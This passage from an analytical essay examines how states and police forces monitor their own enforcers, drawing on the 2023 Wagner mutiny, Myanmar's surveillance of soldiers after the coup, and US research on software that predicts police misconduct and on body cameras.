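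According to passages quoted in Mediaite's *New Reporting Sheds Light on Why the Wagner Mutiny Was Launched*, the Journal could not determine how the FSB found out, or whether its source was General Sergei Surovikin, the commander of the aerospace forces. Western officials believed Prigozhin might have confided his intentions to Surovikin. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that Surovikin knew in advance. That claim is shaky because much of the information was preliminary and, as the Times noted, American officials had an interest in damaging a general they considered unusually competent. The Russia specialist Mark Galeotti, quoted by DW, suggested that Surovikin's opponents might have planted the story.

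A Foreign Affairs essay, quoted in Political Wire's *Putin's Security Crisis* (2023), says that the FSB had informants inside Wagner but seems neither to have stopped the mutiny nor to have warned the Kremlin. This contradicts the Post's account. The essay appeared nearly three weeks before that account, so it was written without the Post's sources, but those sources were officials from countries hostile to Putin and may have been wrong.

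Both could be partly right if the warning came from a source other than the informants. The Insider reports that the mutiny surprised even high-ranking and well-informed members of Wagner. An informant among the fighters could have reported that the men admired Prigozhin and despised Shoigu, but not the date of the mutiny, which Prigozhin had told only a few people. The Stasi's network in the East German army would have had the same weakness.

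Electronic surveillance could evidently detect the preparations, since Western agencies did so. CNN's sources said the Americans knew where and how Wagner planned to advance. These reports do not establish whether Russian agencies made comparable intercepts. Russian agencies could tell that Prigozhin was dangerous without intercepts, because he had spent three weeks on Telegram accusing the military leadership of treason and demanding capital punishment for defence officials.

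### What they did with the warning

The authorities tightened security at several strategic sites, according to the Post's sources cited in Ukrinform's *Putin appeared “paralyzed” by mutiny despite being informed*. Boris Grozovski writes in Kennan Institute's *Putin, the Weak Strongman. Part I* that the FSB also warned Shoigu and Gerasimov, who left the headquarters in Rostov before Wagner arrived. But nobody arrested Prigozhin, though a European security official told the Post that Putin had had time to order it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Putin forewarned of rebellion 2-3 days in advance* (2023) reports that the authorities took no other measures beforehand.

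Once the mutiny had begun, the FSB opened a criminal case and called on Wagner's own soldiers to arrest their leader. The journalists Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov, writing for the think tank CEPA, found this very peculiar, since the Russian security services can make arrests themselves. The enforcer regress had become very short, as the state was asking the suspect's men to enforce the law against him. Borogan and Soldatov also write that the FSB's military counterintelligence officers assigned to Wagner "did nothing", and that its Rostov department barricaded itself in its headquarters.

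Wagner took Rostov without firing a shot, according to the Kennan Institute. The column then met only sporadic resistance, mostly from the air. Wagner shot down six helicopters and a plane, and Borogan and Soldatov say at least 12 airmen died. Those crews had obeyed orders at great risk. Prigozhin claimed that other pilots had refused to attack, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Borogan and Soldatov describe National Guard units on the ground wandering around the Rostov region and taking care to avoid Wagner.

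The Insider has the most detailed reports of disobedience. Its FSB source said that the 45th Brigade of the airborne forces and some other units, including parts of the National Guard, did not come out when ordered to meet Prigozhin. A police officer in Rostov said that his superiors announced an emergency plan called Fortress but nobody started it. When the duty officer phoned policemen at home, many did not answer or were already drunk. His replacement said that if Prigozhin wanted the weapons store, he would open it, and asked who would feed his children if he played the hero.

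These stories are believable, but each relies on an anonymous source, and none is backed by a written order that a unit ignored. The police officer said calls went unanswered because it was Saturday night, but 23 June was a Friday. This may be an innocent mistake, since he was recalling a chaotic night. The Insider's story of a Russian general who kept drinking after his headquarters summoned him comes from a Ukrainian intelligence officer, whose job includes discrediting Russian generals.

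### Why did so few people stop him?

The warning seems to have disrupted the mutiny, although it did not prevent it. The Journal's Western sources believed that the original plot had a good chance of success and failed because somebody leaked it, which forced Prigozhin to improvise. He had lost his hostages before he reached Rostov. Detection without follow-through can explain why Prigozhin was not deterred, since the expected penalty would have been too small with p high and q close to zero, but it does not account for this disruption.

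If that is right, detection helped to defeat him without anyone punishing him. The condition p × q × L > g covers only deterrence, so it misses this benefit. A warning can also help by letting the targets get out of the way. The Turkish plotters in 2016 also did worse after starting early. The argument depends on how good the original plan was, though. Picheta's *Wall Street Journal: Wagner boss planned to capture top Russian defense chiefs* reports that two European security sources told CNN Prigozhin had probably talked of capturing the two men, but there was no assessment of whether he had a credible plan to do so. Somebody must also have told Prigozhin that the plan had leaked, so information was escaping in both directions.

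Another possibility is that Putin hesitated. The Post's sources said that he issued no orders for most of 24 June, and CIA director William Burns said that for much of the 36 hours Russia's security services, military and decision-makers "appeared to be adrift". Putin promised harsh punishment on television at 10 a.m., but the speech was not an operational order. Lukashenko said that Putin had already decided to "whack" Wagner when they spoke, and that he talked Putin out of it. Putin appears more decisive in this account than in the one from the Post's sources, but it may be self-serving because it credits Lukashenko with saving Russia.

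Lassila and Zavadskaya think Putin had very likely convinced himself that Prigozhin would submit to the ministry. Lukashenko's later comment, quoted by the Kennan Institute, is consistent with this. He said, "We missed it", and explained that they had seen the conflict develop and thought it would go away. If so, the failure was partly one of judgment, because Putin had a warning but, after years of Prigozhin's usefulness and bluster, did not think it meant a march on Moscow.

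Officers may also have been waiting to see who would win. Borogan and Soldatov imagine two generals held by Wagner in Rostov, a deputy defence minister and a deputy head of military intelligence, wondering whether Prigozhin still had direct access to Putin. If they used force and Putin then made peace with Prigozhin, Putin might blame the generals for the bloodshed. The deal that evening showed that this worry was reasonable, because it gave the mutineers security guarantees even though Putin had called the mutiny a betrayal that morning.

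In the model's terms, an officer with no sympathy for Wagner could still have a large g, because doing nothing spared him the risk of fighting for a president who might change his mind. His choice also depended on what he expected other officers to do. The analyst Can Kasapoglu notes that there were no major defections to Wagner and thinks a politicised and corrupt chain of command probably paralysed most units. Passive officers, like policemen who privately decide to refuse an order, do not form a plot that surveillance could detect.

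The most mundane explanation is a shortage of troops. Sergey Migdal, quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian security officers had no desire to fight Wagner mercenaries* (2023), says almost all of Russia's military units were at the front. In TASS's *National Guard chief explains why Wagner was able to advance so rapidly*, Zolotov says he deliberately concentrated his forces near Moscow, because Wagner would have cut through scattered ones "like a knife through butter". He was defending his own performance, but concentrating lightly armed men was sensible against a column with tanks. Lukashenko said Putin had barely 10,000 men to defend the capital, including cadets and police. However, the shortage does not explain what happened in Rostov, where, according to Borogan and Soldatov, the military had a heavy presence but offered no resistance.

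These explanations apply to different moments. Before 23 June, apparently nobody ordered Prigozhin's arrest, so no unit could have disobeyed such an order. The evidence for that period points to bad judgement and indecision, as with the East German leadership's silence during the Leipzig march in 1989. During Wagner's march, unclear orders, fear, sympathy for Prigozhin and a lack of heavy weapons probably all played a part, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. More surveillance would have done little about any of these problems. It might even have made Putin more hesitant if it had accurately shown him how few officers were ready to fight.

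Punishment eventually came on 23 August, when an explosion brought down Prigozhin's private jet and killed him. Lassila and Zavadskaya treat his death as the Kremlin's work, which is the natural reading, though nobody has proved it in court. In July a military intelligence officer had told The Insider that something like this would happen, reasoning that Putin could act once Prigozhin's popularity had faded. By August many of Prigozhin's fighters had left him and signed contracts with the ministry. Arresting him in June, when he was leading a column, would have taken thousands of willing soldiers, whereas killing a passenger on a plane takes very few. Follow-through therefore depends on the ruler's timing as well as his men's loyalty, and one way to raise q is to separate the target from his troops first.

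It is less clear what consequences the officers who had stood aside faced. Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the mutiny gave Shoigu an opportunity to investigate Prigozhin's allies in the armed forces, above all Surovikin. But that concerned Prigozhin's suspected friends, and there were presumably far too many passive officers to punish.

Putin also returned to counterbalancing, even though Wagner itself had begun as a convenient extra force. Three days after the mutiny, Zolotov announced that the National Guard would receive tanks and heavy weapons (Meduza, *Russian National Guard head says his forces to receive heavy weaponry*, 2023). The Kremlin then allowed regional governors to set up armed companies, with the National Guard supervising their creation. Lassila and Zavadskaya see the logic but warn that spreading weapons so widely may become a "ticking time bomb".

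### Drones that watch and attack

A Russian infantryman at the front in Ukraine is in a much weaker position than Prigozhin was, because his own side may be able to watch and kill him with the same drone. In October 2025 the independent Russian outlet Verstka published an investigation into officers accused of killing their own men. It included accounts of commanders ordering drone operators to drop explosives on soldiers who were wounded or retreating. These accounts rest largely on testimony and do not establish how common the practice is.

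They are also hard to check. Both armies use similar small drones, so a body on the ground may not show which side attacked, and a video of a strike may not show whether the man was deserting. This makes it easy to hide such killings or to allege them falsely. Commanders also have ordinary reasons to fly drones over their own troops, such as guiding an attack or finding the wounded, so a friendly drone overhead is not in itself a threat.

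Suppose a private climbs out of a trench and walks towards the rear. A drone's camera films him (collecting). The operator, or an officer watching the same video, concludes that he is running away (judging). The officer orders an attack (deciding), and the operator releases a grenade (acting). All four steps can take a few minutes. The drone is involved only in collecting and acting, and a person still flies it and decides what to do with it.

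Arming a surveillance drone does more to help a commander act against deserters than to help him detect them. A captain arresting a deserter must find him, approach a man with a rifle and perhaps persuade other soldiers to help. A drone operator is out of the deserter's range and need not know him or hear him plead. The operator also needs few accomplices, so a commander can credibly threaten deserters with a handful of reliable operators, even if most of his infantry would refuse to shoot a comrade.

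The operator is still an enforcer, and he can shirk by flying past the man, dropping the grenade in an empty field or claiming to have lost the signal. These evasions are harder if his officer is watching the video, which raises p for the operator. But the officer must be willing to punish him, and may be reluctant because trained operators are valuable. The enforcer regress is shorter here than in an ordinary military police force, but it remains.

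Mistakes are also more serious than with a scoring system such as the FETÖ-Meter, because a wrongly dismissed officer can at least appeal, while a drone operator who drops a grenade on the wrong soldier cannot undo it. A man walking away from the front may be a deserter, but he may also be wounded, carrying a message or following an order that the operator has not heard, and he would look much the same on camera in each case.

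A drone is also most useful against people who cannot fight back. A few infantrymen in an open field have little protection from it, but a column like Wagner's brings its own air defences, and Wagner had shown by June 2023 that it could use them. The method may hold a trench without protecting a ruler from a mutinous commander, who may well have drone operators of his own.

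## Myanmar: soldiers watched online and in barracks

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army, the Tatmadaw, overthrew the elected government, and over the next two months the security forces killed hundreds of people during protests. Some soldiers and police officers refused to take part and joined the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM), a mass strike of state employees. Those who escaped have described how the army watched them, reading their Facebook posts and confining them and their families to their bases.

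*Defecting soldiers are a significant symbolic blow to Myanmar's military rule*, by Ah Lynn and Kyed, summarises a study for the Danish Institute for International Studies that drew on defectors who had spoken publicly by October 2021. Many had left because of the violence against civilians and because they found the army corrupt and exploitative. Those who stayed faced indoctrination, isolation and dependence on patrons, and feared what would happen to their relatives if they left.

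### Reading posts and taking away phones

DW's *Myanmar defectors reveal junta's grip on soldiers' lives* (2021) is based on messages and calls with three defectors, one a lieutenant in India and the others senior officers hiding in Myanmar. All three said an army team checked every Facebook post, share and like by soldiers and their families. One said soldiers had to hand over their log-in details. A soldier who posted about politics could be jailed for three or four weeks or lose his promotion. One of the three had attended a course on intercepting phone calls and tapping into security cameras, but did not know how widely the army did this. DW could not verify these accounts, though they agreed on key points.

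The Irish Times' *Inside Myanmar's army*, a reprint of New York Times interviews from March 2021, has similar accounts from four officers, two of whom had not deserted. They said their superiors watched them constantly, both in barracks and on Facebook.

Supporters of the army also read soldiers' posts. Frontier Myanmar's *'Watermelon suppression'* (2022) describes Telegram channels that published critical posts by soldiers and police and demanded action against them. In December 2021, a Facebook account that apparently belonged to a police lieutenant colonel, Zaw Win Ko, compared soldiers who had driven into a protest to "savage animals". The authorities reportedly arrested him two months later, and a Telegram account with 100,000 subscribers claimed credit. The claim may have been a boast, but such channels gave the army unpaid informants, though these informants could judge people only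 by their posts.

The army often preferred to keep its soldiers offline, where online monitoring could not reach them. A former lance corporal said that only trusted officers had access to phones, according to *Defecting to Myanmar's Spring Revolution* (2024). The report summarises about 54 online panels and was published by People's Goal, a group founded by officers who defected. The officers interviewed in March 2021 thought that cuts to mobile data were meant to isolate doubtful troops as much as the public.

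The army had good reason to worry about phones, because soldiers used them to escape. BBC's *Defecting online* describes People's Embrace, a network that advertised on Facebook, asked would-be defectors to get in touch on Telegram and vetted them before helping them out. An air force veteran in AFP's *The online activists helping Myanmar troops desert* spent several weeks planning his escape with People's Goal. If the army took soldiers' phones away, it cut them off from recruiters but could no longer read what the soldiers wrote.

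There is less evidence about informers in the barracks. The army has its own security service, the Office of the Chief of Military Security Affairs, but these defectors say much more about their commanders than about the service's officers. A former sergeant told People's Goal that commanders had to report daily on their soldiers' activities and that soldiers did not trust each other at all. His account would be consistent with a network of informers, but it includes no figure to compare with the Stasi's one in 13. The army also tried to infiltrate the groups that helped defectors, so a soldier who contacted one could not be sure who was answering.

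### Families inside the fence

The army did the rest of its monitoring without computers. Most officers and their families live in military compounds, and after the coup most could not leave for more than 15 minutes without permission. DW's sources said superiors could inspect a soldier's home at any time, and wives could not wear red, the colour of the party the army had overthrown. Defectors told People's Goal that the army had confiscated most soldiers' civilian identity cards. An officer's wife in Mandalay said the men on her husband's base lined up every day and night to give their names.

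The officer's wife spoke to the news site Myanmar Now in April 2021. She lived outside the base, and the army had made her give up her Facebook account and two phone numbers. Her husband's superiors asked him whether he wanted a promotion or a year or two in prison. In the site's *Junta uses control over military families to prevent defections, say army insiders*, Captain Lin Htet Aung, who had just defected, said that families in the compounds had "basically been kidnapped". Than Lwin Times' *Military council threatens not to guarantee safety of junta families leaving military* reported that families in Mon State could leave only for important matters and with an escort. Most of the wives wanted to flee but stayed because of their husbands, and many of the husbands stayed because of their families.

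Holding families gives the army a way to punish defectors who are out of its reach. Once a defector has reached India or an area controlled by an ethnic armed group, the army can hardly arrest him, so follow-through (q) is close to zero even if detection (p) is perfect. But his wife and children are still behind a guarded gate, where a few guards are enough to punish them. A soldier who cares about them therefore faces a penalty even if his own escape is certain.

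A soldier can avoid this threat by taking his family with him, but a family is slower and more conspicuous than a man on his own. Holding families hostage also requires guards, and the army was short of them. A private's wife told People's Goal that when the men went to the front, the army left one soldier in command of the wives, gave the women small arms and a few bullets, and had them patrol the base.

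### How many left, and when

Most counts of defectors come from the opposition. Lin Htet Aung, by then a leader of People's Embrace, said most defectors had left in 2021, in Al Jazeera's *Defections from Myanmar military slow as generals tighten grip* (March 2023). Kyed's later total, in New Mandala's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar*, is based on people registered with the National Unity Government (NUG), the opposition's parallel government.

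| Date of estimate | Reported in | Soldiers | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Ah Lynn and Kyed | 2,000 | – |
| December 2021 | Frontier Myanmar | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| March 2023 | Al Jazeera | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 2024 | New Mandala | 4,000 | 10,000 |

People's Goal gives a higher total, more than 15,000 by late 2023, but this includes militia members. The opposition has an interest in reporting large numbers, although the NUG vets people before registering them. Its register leaves out soldiers who simply went home, and Kyed thinks they outnumbered registered defectors. The army may not know how many soldiers left either. Defectors say officers often failed to report deserters so they could keep collecting the deserters' pay.

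Ah Lynn and Kyed put the army's strength at 300,000 to 350,000, so the 2,000 soldiers who had defected by November 2021 were about 0.6 percent of it. Selth argued in *Could defections threaten the survival of Myanmar's military regime?* (2021) that only the defection of senior officers and major combat units would seriously weaken the regime.

Defections slowed during 2022. The army had stepped up its monitoring of soldiers' communications after the first wave, and it was also passing death sentences on defectors in hiding. Soldiers still in barracks also knew that defectors who had hoped for asylum in Australia were living hand to mouth in India. Those most disgusted by the coup had probably left already.

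Defections by front-line soldiers surged in 2023. Ethnic armed groups began a large offensive, Operation 1027, that October, and more than 6,000 soldiers, including entire battalions, surrendered within about six months. Nothing suggests that the army had relaxed its surveillance. The army was losing, and soldiers who had put up with the surveillance for two years now expected to die if they stayed. The progress of the war seems to have affected the number of defections and surrenders more than monitoring did.

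### Deterred, delayed or provoked

Monitoring and threats delayed some soldiers' escapes. Captain Kaung Thu Win waited five months to flee, until his wife and their newborn child could travel. The BBC's *Myanmar military hit hard by defections, soldiers refusing to fight* (2023) describes a soldier who was badly beaten with a rifle butt the first time he tried to leave his base and escaped the second time.

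The army's controls also drove some people to leave. A military nurse told People's Goal that the army had jailed her for subversive posts she had never written. When she returned to the hospital, her colleagues shunned her, and she joined the CDM. Another soldier defected after the army refused to let him visit his wife in hospital, where she died after a motorbike accident. A former sergeant told Al Jazeera that he fled because his commander had found out that he had warned dissident teachers of a raid. Like the Turkish officers on the ByLock list, he faced punishment if he stayed.

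It is much harder to say how many soldiers the army deterred from defecting. Lin Htet Aung guessed in 2021 that about 75 percent would leave if somebody protected their families, and a research organisation later told a People's Goal forum that about 73 percent wished to defect. In an army of 300,000, 73 percent would be 219,000 soldiers, but only about 4,000 formally defected. Either the controls worked extremely well or, more likely, people who campaign for defection overestimate how many soldiers agree with them. If the estimates are right, an accurate test for disloyalty would not help the army much, because it could not jail three-quarters of its soldiers.

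Defectors' accounts cannot show how effective monitoring is, because defectors are the people it failed to stop. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers in one army want to leave, and surveillance and threats stop 950 of them (95 percent). In another army, only 60 want to leave, and the same measures stop 10 (17 percent). In either case, 50 soldiers get out, and a journalist who interviews them will hear 50 stories about strict surveillance and how to get past it.

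Defectors may also exaggerate the army's control over them, because that helps explain why they did not leave sooner. Other witnesses have different biases. The Washington Post (2024) interviewed 13 soldiers and read testimony from 19 more, including prisoners who had not chosen to leave, but police allied with the rebels had compiled the testimony. The two officers who had not deserted when they spoke to the New York Times were unhappy enough to risk speaking. The most useful evidence would be the army's own records of the people it caught and honest answers from those who considered leaving and decided against it, but neither is public.

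### The watermelons

Some disloyal soldiers stayed in uniform and passed information to the resistance. People call them watermelons because they are green like the army on the outside and red like the opposition on the inside. BBC's *Soldier-spies in Myanmar help pro-democracy rebels make crucial gains*, from December 2024, describes a major it calls Kyaw, who leaked military information to rebel militias and gave them part of his pay. He had thought of defecting, but now says he cannot because he would be abandoning his ageing parents. He probably did the army more damage by staying than he would have done from a refugee camp. A former master sergeant in the resistance told People's Goal that he usually tries to persuade soldiers who want to defect to stay and share information instead.

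Kyaw always behaves like a firm supporter of the army, so checks on his Facebook account or attendance would presumably count in his favour. As with China's grid workers, good conduct at work does not prove loyalty. Still, he stopped leaking for a while when he heard that the army was conducting sweeps for watermelons.

A navy corporal called Moe also leaked information about weapons and troop movements. When the navy was about to send him to another dangerous front, the resistance smuggled him out through monasteries and safe houses. Soldiers came the next morning and interrogated his wife, Cho, who told them nothing. She and the children later fled too. The army was therefore not certain to punish a defector's family, even when it could reach them.

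Lin Htet Aung says there are thousands of watermelons, but nobody outside the resistance can check this. The selection problem applies here too, since spies the army has caught are unlikely to give interviews. But the resistance has a special unit to handle watermelons, and its commanders say tip-offs led to several major attacks. Some serving soldiers have evidently stayed undetected for long periods.

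### Checkpoints and conscripts

Since 2022 the regime has been building a database of its population that includes biometric data. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) reports that the database marks people wanted for arrest. Officials have checked travellers against it at airports since at least 2023 and at highway checkpoints since March 2025. Between 7 March and 21 May that year, police in Mandalay Region arrested 1,657 people this way. They included alleged deserters from the army and police, but the report does not state how many.

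The opposition and the press call the system PSMS, usually said to stand for Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System. Campaign groups say it uses artificial intelligence and facial recognition, but Frontier Myanmar's sources said that in practice officials were just checking personal details against the database by hand. At one checkpoint, a policeman with a tablet had no time to check everyone on a bus, so he picked out young people from regions where the resistance was strong. Mizzima (2026) reports an opposition claim that the system now holds data on about 50,000 targeted people.

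The army has also begun issuing biometric identity cards to its members. A former sergeant told People's Goal that soldiers used to have both a civilian and a military card, and could travel on the civilian one. He expected the new cards to make it much harder to get through a checkpoint undetected. The cards are probably the most useful result of the army's digital monitoring so far because they raise the chance of catching a soldier after he has left, although they don't reveal his intentions while he is still in barracks.

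The database still depends on the people at the checkpoint. According to BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, an order issued in August confirmed that officials were using the system to arrest deserters. Yet the same report describes a government employee on strike who tried to cross the border at Tachileik. The officer scanned his card, showed him the words "Black List" on the screen and did not arrest him. BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* reports that tighter checks have brought more extortion. An official who takes money from travellers may well take it from a deserter. False identity papers are also fairly easy to buy, according to the Danish Immigration Service's *Myanmar* (2025).

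The same report describes the conscripts the army has relied on since it activated a conscription law in February 2024. By October 2025 it had drafted roughly 70,000 to 75,000 people, using local officials' registers of every household. The law sets a term of two years for most recruits, extendable to five in an emergency. But the Chin Human Rights Organization, one of the report's sources, knew of no conscript the army had officially discharged by August 2025, and said the army released only those physically unable to fight. A conscript with no discharge date to wait for has more to gain by deserting (g) than a soldier who expects to go home.

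### Would digital monitoring have been enough?

Digital surveillance alone probably would not have kept most soldiers from deserting, at least before 2025. The army confined soldiers and their families within weeks of the coup but began tablet checks on highways four years later, so the checks cannot explain why most soldiers stayed in the meantime. Its Facebook monitoring was already running in 2021 and did not prevent the first wave of defections. Without confinement, a soldier who kept his opinions to himself could have taken his family to visit relatives and never come back, and the army would not have found out until the next roll call.

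With a complete database and honest staff, checkpoints might now stop some of these families on the road. But the army has no checkpoints in areas held by the resistance, so it cannot use the database to catch deserters who get there.

No known unit had digital monitoring without confinement, so the police are the closest available comparison. By most counts, more than twice as many people left the police as left the army. If police officers live less isolated lives than soldiers, as seems likely, this would suggest that confinement mattered. But protesters were inviting police to cross over within days of the coup, while they still regarded soldiers as killers, so more police may have left simply because they had somewhere to go.

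Confinement is also vulnerable because it relies on commanders to enforce it. A former captain told People's Goal that some regimental commanders had surrendered with their whole regiments after arranging for the soldiers' families to defect with them. These commanders were supposed to report on their soldiers and keep them on the base.

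## United States: software that flags police officers

Authoritarian governments do not publish how often their monitoring is wrong or what they do with its findings. Much of the best evidence on accuracy therefore comes from the United States, where some police forces have let outside researchers test their systems, sometimes in randomised trials.

The comparison has limits. American departments use this software to look for misconduct, not disloyalty, and an officer who beats suspects may be loyal to his chief. Misconduct also tends to have a victim who can complain, while people outside a plot may not know about it until the plotters act. Unions and courts protect American officers, so a chief cannot dismiss everyone above a certain score the way the Turkish navy did.

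### BrainMaker

Chicago's police superintendent, Matt Rodriguez, announced BrainMaker on 1 July 1994, according to the Chicago Justice Project, an advocacy group. It was a commercial neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The department started using it partly because the police union had complained that human supervisors were arbitrary and subjective (Police Professional's *Forecasting officer ‘aggression’ technique can be template for performance and training*).

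The Internal Affairs Division, which investigates officers, gave the BrainMaker program the records of about 200 officers who had lost their jobs or resigned under investigation. *Neural nets make Chicago blues see red* (Helmore, 1996) lists some of the data, including age, race, sex, traffic accidents, lost badges or weapons, and sick leave. *Neural Network Red-Flags Police Officers With Potential For Misconduct*, by the vendor, California Scientific, adds education, marital status and performance reports. The program then searched the records of the 12,500 serving officers for similar patterns and picked out 91, or 0.7 percent. About half of the 91 were already in counselling.

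This overlap is mildly encouraging, because the software flagged about 45 people whom the department had also identified. The other 45 could have been false positives or officers whom supervisors had missed, and nobody seems to have published what happened to them.

The choice of examples was also a problem. A program that learns from dismissed officers learns to predict dismissal, but many bad officers are never dismissed. In 1997 a mayoral commission looked into ten Chicago officers accused of robbing drug dealers. According to The View From The Ground's *Kicking the Pigeon # 13*, investigators had upheld only five of the 133 complaints against the ten officers. Before the scandal broke, men like these would not have been among BrainMaker's examples of bad officers.

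The union president, Bill Nolan, called the program "another form of Big Brother watching you" and suggested that detectives use it to solve all the murders. Statisticians objected that a neural network does not show how it reaches a conclusion. After the union protested, the department promised not to discipline anyone because of a flag. Raymond Risley of Internal Affairs described BrainMaker as a chance for officers to rehabilitate themselves, and said that "if an officer refuses to participate, nothing happens to him". Staff also reviewed the results by hand and removed officers they considered clear anomalies.

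According to Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice*, the head of Internal Affairs testified that the system had produced lists every three months from the beginning of 1995 to mid-1996. The lists had gone missing, and it was unclear whether anybody had acted on them. Lawyers for alleged victims of police abuse claimed that a sergeant had deleted the lists after the lawyers began asking for them. This is a claim by one side in a lawsuit, but it suggests a motive besides the union's anger, since victims can use a list of risky officers in court against a city that has done nothing about them.

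The department abandoned BrainMaker in 1996. California Scientific wrote that the program was "apparently terminated due to its controversial nature", while the police department's general counsel said only that the department had been unable to implement it. Union opposition is the best-supported explanation. In late 1997 officials were considering trying BrainMaker again, but only in close cooperation with the union.

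### Predicting misconduct in Chicago

Chicago returned to the idea two decades later, under outside pressure. In the Hoover Institution's *Can We Predict Police Misconduct?*, the economist Jens Ludwig recalls that the police at first effectively told his research centre not to call. At the end of 2015, the release of a video of an officer shooting a teenager, Laquan McDonald, led to a federal investigation. It ended in a consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement that required the department to identify officers at high risk of misconduct. The police then asked the researchers for help.

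In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) tested how well a model could predict misconduct by police officers. They had records of 12,000 to 13,000 officers a year from 2010 to 2018, or 113,768 yearly observations in all. The model estimated each officer's risk of misconduct in the next two years from complaints, uses of force, arrests and attendance over the previous one, two and five years, along with the officer's current assignment and experience. The researchers tested the model only on officers whose records they had not used to train it.

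They built separate models for on-duty and off-duty misconduct. On-duty misconduct meant a complaint that investigators had upheld, such as one about excessive force. Off-duty misconduct meant any complaint about matters such as domestic incidents, drugs or fights.

| | On duty | Off duty |
|---|---|---|
| All officers with misconduct in the next two years | 1.9% | 5% |
| Officers in the riskiest 1% who had misconduct | 12.3% | 29.9% |
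| Share of all officers with misconduct whom the riskiest 5% included | 22% | 19% |

Given one officer with later on-duty misconduct and one without, the model ranks the first as riskier about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The 1 percent of officers it ranked as riskiest were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to have an upheld on-duty complaint.

But most flags were still wrong by this measure because the trait is rare, as in the Turkish example. There were about 12,640 officers in an average year, of whom 1.9 percent, or 240, would go on to have on-duty misconduct. A department that flagged the riskiest 5 percent would flag 632 officers. Those would include 22 percent of the 240, or about 53, and the department would miss the other 187. Roughly one flag in twelve would be right.

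Some of the other 579 may have misbehaved without anyone proving it. Investigators upheld only 3.1 percent of on-duty complaints, so the real accuracy could be considerably better than one in twelve. How much better depends on how many of the rejected complaints were true, which is unknown.

A ruler using similar software to look for traitors would probably get worse results. The Chicago model learned from about 2,000 yearly records that preceded upheld misconduct. A military that has had one coup attempt in a decade has far fewer confirmed examples to train a model on, and future plotters may not resemble the earlier ones.

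#### Counting complaints

The best sign of future trouble was a long record of incidents, even minor ones. When the researchers limited the model to complaints that investigators had upheld, its ability to predict misconduct fell by nearly half. They also compared two ways of flagging about 7 percent of officers. Among officers flagged for an upheld complaint in the previous five years, 3 percent later had an upheld complaint, compared with 5 percent of those flagged for having the most complaints of any kind.

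A department can get much of this benefit without machine learning. Ranking officers by the number of complaints against them in the previous two years identified about three-quarters as many officers with later on-duty misconduct as the full model did. So a large part of the model's useful information came from people who reported what they had seen an officer do. Unlike informants, they complained openly, but the system relied on their reports in much the same way. If citizens had been too frightened to complain, the model would have had much less information to use.

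Stoddard and colleagues also worried that they might be predicting "clout". If well-connected officers can get complaints dismissed, a model trained on upheld complaints may learn to flag officers who lack connections. The researchers could test this because investigators began upholding many more complaints in 2017 while complaints and uses of force fell, which suggests that investigations had improved. They trained one model on the earlier data and another on the later data, and compared their flags for 2017.

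| Flagged by | Later upheld on-duty misconduct |
|---|---|
| Both models | 27% |
| Later model only | 22.1% |
| Earlier model only | 6% |
| All officers | 2.9% |

The earlier model had missed a group of officers who were nearly as risky as those both models flagged. Bad records had weakened the model, but its flags were still better than chance. The distortion could be much worse in an army where a general is plotting and his protégés are immune from complaints.

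The researchers tested a common police objection, that such systems punish hard work because officers who make more arrests attract more complaints. When they adjusted the scores for each officer's activity and assignment, 70 percent of the officers flagged for on-duty risk stayed on the list. Where the adjusted and original scores disagreed, the original scores predicted better. The FETÖ-Meter, by contrast, counted professional success directly against an officer.

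Whether one correct flag in twelve is good enough depends on how the department uses the flags. The researchers proposed using them to select officers for training, which costs little and does little harm to an officer flagged by mistake. They calculate that if the training reduced misconduct by 20 percent, choosing officers by their number of complaints rather than at random would save the government more than it cost. If each flag led to dismissal or arrest, eleven of every twelve officers punished would have been flagged wrongly.

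### Does being recorded change behaviour?

People file complaints only after the event. Many American cities bought body cameras for their police officers in the 2010s in the hope that the cameras would prevent misconduct.

The largest test was in Washington, D.C., in 2015 and 2016. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) assigned 1,189 officers at random to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. They randomized within each police district and special unit so that the two groups would be similar, and compared records of force and complaints over at least seven months. Most officers kept to their assignment. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

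The cameras made no detectable difference. Officers with cameras used force an estimated 74 more times a year per 1,000 officers, but the standard error was 87, so the true effect could easily be anywhere from a fall of about 97 to a rise of about 245. Complaints rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41, which could also be chance. The cameras also had no clear effect on arrests for disorderly conduct or the other outcomes.

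Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations for finding no effect. Officers without cameras might have behaved better because they often worked beside colleagues who had them, but about a third of calls involved only officers without cameras, and neither group's record changed noticeably when the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have had any effect that cameras can have, so the researchers looked at night-time incidents, when fewer people film, and again found no effect. They concede that the cameras might have reduced force that officers never reported, which their data could not show, but they find a large hidden effect implausible.

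Washington may be unusual. *Body-worn Cameras*, a government research guide from CrimeSolutions, includes a trial in which cameras significantly reduced both complaints and reported force, and one in Milwaukee that it rates as ineffective.

A simpler possibility is that hardly anyone watches the recordings. An unwatched video doesn't raise the probability of detection (p) much unless a citizen complains and an investigator looks for it, so an officer who knows this has little reason to behave differently.

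### Software that listens to the recordings

Companies now sell software that reviews recordings automatically. The best-known product, from the Chicago firm Truleo, transcribes body-camera audio, checks it for language such as insults and threats, and alerts supervisors. It can also identify good conduct. Michigan Public (2024) describes the police chief of Alameda, California, looking up a traffic stop in which the software found a "high degree of professionalism", partly because the officer had quickly explained why he stopped the car.

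Randomised trials of this kind of software have only recently appeared. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports one trial in each of two large agencies. In a department under a consent decree, officers whose recordings the software audited had significantly fewer interactions that fell below professional standards. In an agency with no outside oversight, audited officers instead had more interactions that were rated highly professional. Adams and colleagues call the findings "mixed but positive", which seems fair, though the results would be stronger if the same measure had improved in both agencies. The difference may be because officers under a consent decree had more to fear from a bad mark, but two agencies are too few to establish that.

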